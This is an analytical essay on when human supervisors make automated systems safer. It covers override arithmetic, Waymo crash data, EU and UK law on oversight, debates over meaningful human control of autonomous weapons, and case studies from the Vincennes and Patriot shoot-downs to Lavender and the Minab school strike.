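A person who can override a machine prevents some accidents and causes others. Suppose an automatic system fails dangerously at a rate of *h* per hour, and a human supervisor catches a share *c* of those failures before they hurt anyone. The supervisor also causes accidents at a rate of *o* per hour by overriding the system when it is working properly. Adding the supervisor changes the accident rate from *h* to *h*(1 − *c*) + *o*. The supervisor therefore reduces accidents only if *h* × *c* is greater than *o*.

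The figures below are hypothetical. The supervisor catches 90 per cent of failures and causes two accidents per 100,000 hours.

| Accidents per million hours | System fails once in 10,000 hours | System fails once in 1 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supervisor | 100 | 1 |
| Failures the supervisor misses | 10 | 0.1 |
| Accidents the supervisor causes | 20 | 20 |
| Total with a supervisor | 30 | 20.1 |

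The supervisor prevents 70 per cent of the accidents in the less reliable system but, working just as carefully, makes accidents about 20 times more common in the more reliable one. The break-even failure rate is *o* divided by *c*, which here is one failure in 45,000 hours.

In practice, *c* and *o* depend on the system. People tend to pay less attention to a machine that almost never fails, so *c* may fall as the machine improves. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, was not watching the road. Designers can reduce *o* by limiting the supervisor to actions that are unlikely to cause harm. If a machine has a safe state, a supervisor with only a stop button will cause far fewer accidents than one with a steering wheel.

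This makes human supervision much more useful in case A, where a mistaken abort can do only indirect harm, than in case B. Suppose the munition strikes wrongly once in 100 hours, the operator catches only a tenth of those mistakes, and *o* is still two per 100,000 hours. The operator would prevent 50 times as many accidents as they caused. Even an inattentive operator would be worth having if the radio link worked. A passenger who grabs the wheel of an automated car is much more likely to do harm than an operator who aborts a strike.

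### The safety record of driverless cars

Waymo's taxis are a large public test of operating a machine that can kill without human supervision. Remote staff can help when a car cannot interpret a scene, but no driver sits ready to brake. By June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes compared with an expected 58. Crashes that injured anyone fell by 82 per cent, those that injured pedestrians by 93 per cent, and those that injured cyclists by 86 per cent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

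Waymo compares its taxis with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding their freeway driving. It takes the human drivers' crashes from police records and their mileage from state data, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because American drivers fail to report about a third of them to the police. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, so it may understate its advantage there.

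Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The average human driver is also a fairly weak benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody has comparable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. The average also includes people driving old cars with few safety features, but that seems to explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than people driving newer cars.

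The taxis have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected over this distance, and chance could easily double or halve that number. The cities in the comparison have little snow, and Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. The results also cover only one company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every operator that files crash reports with the US government, but it compares types of crash, not how often they happen, so it cannot show whether other companies' cars are as safe.

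Even if the true reduction were much smaller than 95 per cent, requiring a human to supervise each taxi would be hard to justify on safety grounds. With about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, a supervisor would have very little to prevent and many chances to make things worse. An army could not make the same argument for a munition, because Waymo measured its cars' performance over years of ordinary use, on streets where few people were trying to fool the sensors.

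### Identified and statistical lives

A limit on failures still permits some deaths. The pump in case B would kill about ten of its 100,000 users a year, and most people would find that easier to accept than a doctor who picked ten patients and killed them. The economist Thomas Schelling observed a similar contrast in 1968. People will send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, he wrote, but will hardly react to news that without a new tax, hospitals will get worse and a few more patients will die. Philosophers call the girl an identified life and the unknown patients statistical lives. They disagree about whether the difference matters morally or only affects people's sympathies.

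One defence of the distinction is based on each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. The philosopher Johann Frick has argued that a risky policy can be justified if it is acceptable to each person at that point. A pump user has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a fatal dose in a year. If managing diabetes by hand is more dangerous, every user has a good reason to accept the pump, including the ten who will die. The doctor's victims have no such reason. Simpson and Müller relied on a similar idea when they required an autonomous weapon to reduce the risk to enemy civilians.

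Another defence concerns how concentrated the risk is. One person facing certain death seems to have a stronger claim to help than any of 1,000 people who each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, although one death is expected either way. The philosopher Norman Daniels thinks reasonable people can disagree about how much weight this argument deserves.

Critics reply that statistical deaths are real deaths and that whether a victim is identified can depend on something trivial. Suppose the pump's maker has a sealed envelope naming the ten users who will die this year. If statistical deaths are acceptable, the company may keep selling pumps as long as the envelope stays shut. But if it opens the envelope and does nothing, most people would say it has let ten people die for no reason, and it seems odd that reading a list could make so much difference.

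The best answer is that identifying the victims makes it possible to save them without giving up the benefit to others. Before opening the envelope, the company could save those ten only by recalling all 100,000 pumps, which might kill more people than it saved. Once it has the list, it can replace ten pumps and leave everyone else's alone. A company that could easily open the envelope and chose not to would also be hard to excuse.

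This reasoning supports the proposed rule in case A. When the commander launches the munition, the farmer is a statistical life, one of the people who might be in those four square kilometres. At minute 22, the munition is diving at his tractor, and he will almost certainly die unless someone intervenes. An operator who recognised the tractor could save him, losing only one munition. A low error rate would not excuse the operator for letting him die, and would be a poor excuse for leaving out the abort button if one was practical.

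The farmer also probably lacked a good reason to accept the risk beforehand. A pump user takes a risk to benefit their own health. The farmer gains from the munition only if the army would otherwise have used something worse on his fields, such as artillery. If the army would otherwise have left his fields alone, he bears the risk entirely for other people's benefit.

The soldiers in an armoured vehicle are in a different position. The munition is supposed to kill them, so failure rates don't include their deaths. Functional safety can limit how often a weapon kills people it was not meant to kill, but it cannot settle whether a machine should choose whom to kill, even when it chooses correctly.

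In case B, the cyclist is identified only when it is too late for a person to help. The important decision came earlier, when engineers programmed how the car would respond to a lorry in its path. At that point every cyclist was a statistical life. The engineers could justify the design to cyclists if the car made cycling safer overall, as Waymo's figures suggest its taxis do. The design would be much harder to justify to them if it protected passengers by routinely shifting the danger onto cyclists, even if it reduced total deaths.

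### Oversight in European and British law

Legislators have drawn on both approaches. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar control. The oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, so it is looser than the proposed rule.

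Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. It was due to take effect for many systems that August, but the EU postponed it in an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The stand-alone systems include safety software for road traffic and electricity supply.

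The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 will not cover the munition in case A. It will not apply directly to automated cars either, because the EU regulates their safety under separate vehicle laws.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is closer to the engineers' approach. It defines a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government may authorise a car for automated use if it can travel this way safely and legally. The safety principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a more demanding standard than Waymo's comparison with the average driver.

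Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", in practice a company such as its manufacturer, which has general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. A public register records which company is responsible. Under Part 2 of the Act, a person sitting at the controls while the car drives itself is not guilty of an offence for the way it drives. The car may prompt that person to take over, but it must give them enough time and must deal safely with the situation if they do not respond. They can lose their immunity if they ignore the prompt until the time runs out, or if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

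The company takes over responsibility for how the car drives. The government can fine it or suspend the car's authorisation after a traffic offence, but the company does not simply become the defendant in a careless-driving case. Insurers pay injured people under a 2018 law, as the law firm CMS's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

The Act's criminal penalties for companies focus on dishonesty. A company that withholds safety information from the government or gives it false information commits an offence, and so does any senior manager who consents. If the deception hid an increased risk of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum penalty is 14 years in prison.

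Officials plan to implement the Act in 2027, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The Act will then make clear in advance who is accountable for a car's safety, which is much of what critics of autonomous weapons want. But the company will be accountable for how the car performs in general, and the Act does not require anyone to be able to stop a particular car before it hits a cyclist.

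## What a person needs in order to prevent the harm

The proposed rule, unlike the British Act, requires that someone be able to prevent the particular death. People disagree about what that ability involves, and most of the argument has been about the phrase "meaningful human control".

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 introduced the phrase in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But according to a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. The note said that letting a drone fire this way would be legal if it could properly apply the law of war. Article 36 replied that a human always sets some limits on an autonomous weapon's mission, so a promise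 of human control means little until the government specifies how much control.

The group asked for three things. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reason for attacking any specific object. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. This control has to cover each individual attack, which may include several objects. Control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to make further attacks that each need fresh thought.

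The munition in case A fails this standard. The commander takes a positive action by launching it, but cannot know why it will attack a specific object, because the munition has not found one yet. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro co-founded, asked for an abort button, which Article 36 did not. It also wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and enough time to deliberate about the target.

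Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for an American think tank, objected that hardly any weapon has ever met that standard. Commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a stone from a sling. Horowitz and Scharre still thought that control could be empty. If a person presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it without controlling it in any useful sense. They proposed three elements:

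1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Case A can meet this standard if the commander knows the test results and the fields, although the ICRC and Sari disagree about how much a commander must know at activation.

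The catapult is a poor counterexample to the demand for an abort button, because that demand could be limited to weapons that choose their own targets. Someone firing a catapult cannot recall the stone but has already chosen its target, whereas the munition can still choose after launch, so a person might need to reverse its choice. Horowitz and Scharre give a better example, the automatic guns that at least 30 countries use to protect ships, vehicles and bases. A supervisor can switch such a gun off but has no time to deliberate about each incoming missile, yet few people think the guns are out of control.

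### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wanted a definition of such control that engineers could design to. They started from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see strong reasons to go outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to do it, so the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

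Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one such process. They set two conditions, both necessary for meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the final effect. To do this it must also respond to the relevant facts around it.
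- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may have "legitimate moral reactions" towards them because of those effects and their own role.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. The system would have to detect whether there were children at the target and act accordingly. The philosophers illustrate the point with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It succeeded only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

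Suppose the commander in case A wants to destroy enemy armour while sparing farmers and soldiers who surrender. The munition would usually leave a tractor alone, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a reasonable threshold of reliability may be enough. But if a tank's crew climbed out with their hands raised, a munition that detects only the vehicle's shape and heat would strike every time, because by itself it does not track the commander's reason for sparing them.

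But the operator is also part of the system. While the radio works, the operator can see the raised hands and abort, so the system can respond to a surrender even though the munition alone cannot. If the radio fails at minute 10, the system stops tracking that reason, even though the munition's software is unchanged. An army can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings, just as a city could give automated cars their own lanes if they could not handle cyclists. The army could close the farmland to traffic, for example, but it could not stop enemy soldiers from surrendering there.

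Suppose the test engineers know the software sometimes confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, but think the army's use of it is not their concern. The commander accepts responsibility for the strikes but believes the software never makes this mistake. Nobody meets both halves of the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap. If the commander had read and understood the test results before launch, there would be no gap.

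Tracing allows the responsible decision to come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. A commander who cannot stop the munition at minute 22 may likewise be responsible for having launched it. But this responsibility requires real understanding. The former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon lists what a general would have to consider, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this just because official procedures require it.

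Neither condition requires anyone to be able to stop the machine. The insulin pump in case B could meet both while its user sleeps, because it responds to the user's reason for wearing it, and its engineers understand what it can do and know they are answerable for it. That is sensible for a pump, but it shows that a system can be under meaningful human control without satisfying the proposed rule. Control in this sense also does not make a weapon's use right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control and plainly guilty. The definition also leaves open which reasons are relevant. Someone who thinks a machine should never choose a human target will not accept a list that omits that reason.

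### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

The philosophers' conditions describe what control should achieve, but an army also has to know what to do. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, recommend combining three kinds of limit to make up for what the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know at launch:

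- Limits on the weapon restrict its targets and tasks, the area and time in which it operates, and the effects it can have. They also include ways to deactivate it and fail-safe mechanisms.
- Limits on its surroundings keep civilians out of danger, either because the army uses the weapon only where there are none or because it keeps them away during the operation.
- Supervision lets the user watch the weapon and intervene where necessary.

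Each kind can partly make up for a weakness in another. If the commander in case A expects jamming, the army could shrink the area from 2 km by 2 km to 1 km by 1 km and the flight from 30 minutes to 10. With a quarter of the area and a third of the time, the farmers' exposure would fall to about a twelfth, if they were equally likely to be anywhere at any time. But the munition would find far fewer tanks. Closing the road to civilians would make the farmers safer without reducing the number of tanks found, provided the army controlled the road and people obeyed. But only supervision lets someone respond if a farmer turns up anyway.

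Boulanin and colleagues write that the law requires users to have enough control over a weapon to be reasonably certain of its effects and able to limit them. They add that tighter limits may be needed for ethical reasons, especially on weapons that target people.

### What people know at each moment

People can exercise judgement at five moments, and what they know changes from one to the next. In case A, the possibilities are as follows:

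| Moment | What people decide | What they know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which target profile to use, and how close a match must be | How often the software made mistakes in tests | Where the army will use it, and who will be there |
| Authorisation of the mission | The type of target, the area and the duration | Intelligence about the enemy, and where civilians usually are | Which vehicles will be there on the day |
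| Launch | Whether to send the munition now | What the latest pictures of the fields show | Who will arrive in the next half hour |
| Each engagement | Whether to approve a particular strike | Which vehicle the munition has found, and what is visible around it | Who is inside, and what is outside the picture |
| Abort | Whether to stop a strike under way | Anything that has changed since, such as a crew climbing out | Whether enough time is left |

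In case A, nobody makes the fourth decision because the munition does not require approval. The engineers have months to think but know nothing about the farmer, while the operator can see the farmer's tractor but has only seconds to think.

Diplomats often use "judgement" for the earlier decisions and "control" for the later ones, but not consistently. At a GGE consultation in May 2025, South Africa described judgement as deciding when and how to use a weapon, and control as direct engagement with it throughout the targeting process. Australia counted testing and setting parameters as control. Two states can therefore both support "human judgement and control" but be referring to decisions made at different times.

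### Whether judgement at launch is enough

At that consultation, the GGE's chair asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or lets people exercise control beforehand. Varella (2025) recorded the answers in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects its target. France wanted commanders to limit the mission in time, space and objectives, and operators to monitor the weapon's reliability. It added that some situations called for more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon where feasible. The ICRC asked for control over the weapon's effects, not direct physical control at all times.

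Austria disagreed, saying control is always needed in both the development and engagement phases. Human Rights Watch said control "should be exercised at the time of attack, not long before". It gave the example of proportionality, which requires someone to judge, in surroundings that change quickly, whether a specific attack would do excessive harm to civilians.

How long a person's judgement stays reliable depends largely on how quickly conditions at the target change. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the gunner's judgement has little time to go out of date. By the time the munition in case A strikes, the commander's judgement may be half an hour old. That might not matter for a weapon hunting warships in empty ocean, and Ireland suggested that weapons used on the open sea might need less direct control than those used in towns. Human Rights Watch was wary of this reasoning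 because weapons tend to spread beyond the places their makers intended. That is a good reason to restrict where armies may use them, but it does not show that judgement at launch is inadequate at sea.

On farmland, a commander can still estimate how many civilians are likely to be nearby and decide that destroying a tank is worth the risk, as artillery commanders do. That judgement may be sound for the mission as a whole but badly wrong for a strike where a bus pulls up beside the tank. An operator who sees the bus and can stop the munition must do so under the duty of precautions. The law therefore also requires judgement after launch if someone can still see and intervene. The main disagreement is over whether an army must always keep someone in that position.

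The drafts did not settle whether a person must be able to stop a strike. In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) suggested that states ensure weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction. A munition that destroyed itself at minute 30 would satisfy the second option even if nobody could stop a strike at minute 22. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that some observers at a January consultation wanted the text to require human control over the weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and engaging targets.

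The dispute continued into the GGE's last session, where Panama called the paragraphs on control "the heart of our discussion", according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep in the text the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, and to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Two days later, the chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the GGE adopted its report on 4 September, Türkiye said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a human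 had already authorised.

### Enough time to decide

A person who can intervene after launch still needs enough time to do it. Human Rights Watch made this point about "kill switches" in May 2025, and two hypothetical calculations show how easily time can run out.

Suppose the munition in case A alerts its operator when it begins its final dive, which lasts 6 seconds. The video arrives 1 second late, and the operator needs 8 seconds to recognise the tractor and decide to abort. The operator therefore decides 9 seconds after the dive began, 3 seconds after the munition has killed the farmer, so even a working abort button could not save him.

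In general, a veto can work only if

*w* ≥ *d* + *r* + *a*

where *w* is the warning time before impact, *d* is the video delay, *r* is the time the operator needs to recognise the problem and decide, and *a* is the time the abort command takes to reach the munition and work. If *a* is 1 second, the operator needs 10 seconds of warning, so the munition would have to announce its target at least 4 seconds before diving. Circling for another 4 seconds costs little when the target is a tank in a field. A ship's gun facing an incoming missile may not have 4 seconds to spare.

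Shortening *r* would also help. An operator who had been watching the tractor for a minute might need only 2 seconds to react, bringing the total down to 4. Putting the human in the loop removes the danger altogether, because a slow operator may let the target escape but won't cause the farmer's death.

Waiting for an operator's decision causes trouble when there are many weapons. Suppose one operator needs 20 seconds for each decision and receives five requests a minute. The operator can handle three a minute, so the backlog grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 requests are waiting. A new request would then wait 20 minutes, by which time the target may have moved.

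The operator could keep up by spending 12 seconds on each request instead of 20, but that is too little time for a proper decision. A second operator would raise capacity to six requests a minute, which is only just enough, and requests that came in bursts would still have to wait. If the weapons could strike unless the operator vetoed the strike, two in every five strikes would go ahead before anyone had considered them properly. Varella reported that the Interagency Institute, an observer at the May 2025 consultation, warned that human control is meaningful only while operations move slowly enough for people to follow.

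### A test with four conditions

The proposed rule needs a standard that an inspector could apply to a real person and a real machine. A person is able to prevent a particular harm only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Authority: may this person stop the machine without asking anyone else's permission?
2. Information: will this person learn enough about the target and its surroundings to recognise the harm before it happens?
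3. Time: is the warning longer than all the delays and the time needed to decide, at the busiest workload the army expects?
4. Means: will the control work at that moment, even if the enemy is jamming the radio, and can the machine then stop without hurting anyone?

One person must meet all four conditions at the same time. If a colonel has the authority and a technician has the video, neither can save the farmer unless they can reach each other in time. The rule also requires this person to be answerable for the result. The Bundestag's research service lists similar criteria for effective control, including information, monitoring, effective ways to intervene and the attribution of responsibility, but adds that the weapon must be predictable. Predictability matters most at launch, when the commander must rely on what the munition will probably do.

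At launch, the commander in case A has the authority, the time and the means to prevent every death by keeping the munition on the ground, but has no information about this tractor. At minute 22, an operator with a working radio link has the information and the means, and also the time if the munition gives 10 seconds' warning. If the link fails at minute 10, the operator loses both the information and the means. Because the munition must not be able to kill anyone when nobody can stop it, case A passes only if the link lasts the whole flight or the munition breaks off its mission whenever the link fails.

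The United States objects to any fixed standard of control and would reject the test as too rigid. According to Varella, it told the GGE in May 2025 that control is one way to comply with the law but not the only one. Russia would leave the choice of methods to each state. The American objection is weak for guns that shoot down missiles, which the rule mostly excludes. It is stronger when a munition like the Harpy attacks a radar with a crew beside it. That attack may be lawful, but the test would forbid it if nobody could call the munition back.

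Horowitz and Scharre would object to the fourth condition in particular, because they think a requirement to abort or retarget weapons after launch is infeasible and unprecedented. The test would exempt ordinary shells and guided missiles, because a person has already chosen their targets, but it would rule out "fire and forget" weapons that choose their own targets and are likely to kill someone.

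Other critics would find the test too weak. An operator with a veto can let a strike go ahead by doing nothing, whereas Asaro wants a human to make an informed decision about each use of force. The ICRC supported the GGE's draft measures on control but still wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Safety engineers would object to applying the test to case B, where neither the sleeping pump user nor the car's driver can prevent the harm. They would let the pump run while the user sleeps if its failure rate is low enough.

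## Whether human supervisors prevent wrongful harm in practice

A person with the authority, information, time and means to prevent a death may still not prevent it. Armed forces have put people in charge of automated weapons for decades, and official inquiries into the worst accidents record what those people saw and did.

### The Vincennes

Captain Will Rogers turned the key that fired the USS Vincennes's two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, so a human was in the loop. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had tracked the airliner accurately from the start. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's data tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code.

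Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the radar's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and had less than a minute for the decision. He spent most of that time on a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other made the ship lean over.

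The crew had already misidentified the aircraft. After the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used, the operator querying its transponder kept his equipment pointed at the airfield. He picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. A sailor then checked the flight timetable and found no airliner due. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the sailor's mistake partly to the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

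Shortly before Rogers decided, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same figures on his console but passed the report on without looking at them. He said he "had no reason to doubt" the men who had reported to him.

The inquiry attributed the false reports to stress, but a later explanation puts more of the blame on the system's design. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got an accurate answer about the American jet instead of the airliner. An airport's history page is weak evidence, but the story would explain why a trained man reported the opposite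 of what his screen showed.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings. If Crowe was right, the crew did more harm by initially labelling the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" than by misreading its altitude. The label meant that Rogers needed proof the aircraft was harmless, and he had no time to get it.

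Human judgement did delay the attack. Rogers's adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. On the nearby frigate Sides, Commander David Carlson had concluded that the aircraft was no threat, as he wrote the following year in the US Naval Institute's magazine. He was right, but he had no authority over the Vincennes's missiles.

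The large Aegis screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended that they show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist suggested that the Navy study how stress affects crews on such ships. Crist also sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

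Unlike the Vincennes's crew, who overlooked correct information from their system, American crews in Iraq in 2003 followed a system that was wrong. Their Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had misidentified both aircraft as enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

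The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew thought they were its target and had about a minute to respond. According to a press account of the British inquiry, kept in the AI Incident Database, the Tornado was 16 miles from the battery, descending towards its base in Kuwait. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed, and the Tornado's crew did not know because a power fault had also disabled the warning light. The inquiry found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not taught them enough about spotting false alarms.

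The F/A-18 appeared to be a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness as a precaution. The battery fired because it was in automatic mode. The officer had the authority to stop the attack but did not realise that the order would trigger it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of this war the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

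When friendly flights far outnumber missiles, even very accurate software will mislead its operators. If it misidentifies one friendly flight in 20,000 as a missile, 41,000 flights will produce about two false alarms. If it also detects nine real missiles, roughly one alarm in five will be false, even though the software classifies about 99.995 per cent of friendly flights correctly. An operator who has learned that the system is almost never wrong will therefore trust its alarms too much.

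The board called for more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Royal Air Force began fitting new identification equipment to all its Tornados. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, in a briefing, the Army also blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

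### Lavender in Gaza

Air-defence crews have minutes at most to decide, but the Israeli officers who reviewed the output of Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, usually faced no incoming missile. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call, cites sources who said the officers still spent only about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

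Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for each choice, and one source called the human role a "rubber stamp". The army allowed this after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 10 per cent were errors, including some people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

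If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people should not have been on the list. Checking each target's sex would catch the wrongly listed women but almost none of the wrongly listed men. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would take one person 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The 10 per cent error rate covers only mistakes about who was a militant, and excludes the relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed correctly identified men in their homes.

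The army disputes this account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the army confirmed its intelligence officers use AI, but said the data is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. In a statement to The Guardian, the army said it does not use AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

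Parts of both accounts could be true, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has still made the decision. The dispute is over whether officers really reviewed the names. Six anonymous witnesses broadly agree, which is substantial evidence, but they may not have known how other units worked. Records of how long officers spent on each name would settle the dispute, but the army has not released any.

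### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States used AI on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". The main one was the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. That rate does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, since planners could have prepared many of them well in advance.

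On the first morning, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British group that investigates civilian deaths, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the deaths "correlated" with an American attack. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

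Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The inquiry found that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the data still showed it as part of the base. Later reports agree on this.

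Press reports also describe missed chances to correct the mistake. Walls, separate entrances and a playground were visible in satellite images years before the attack. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The targeting software displayed such warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

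AI's role in the mistake is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. David Petraeus, a retired general who was not part of the inquiry, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

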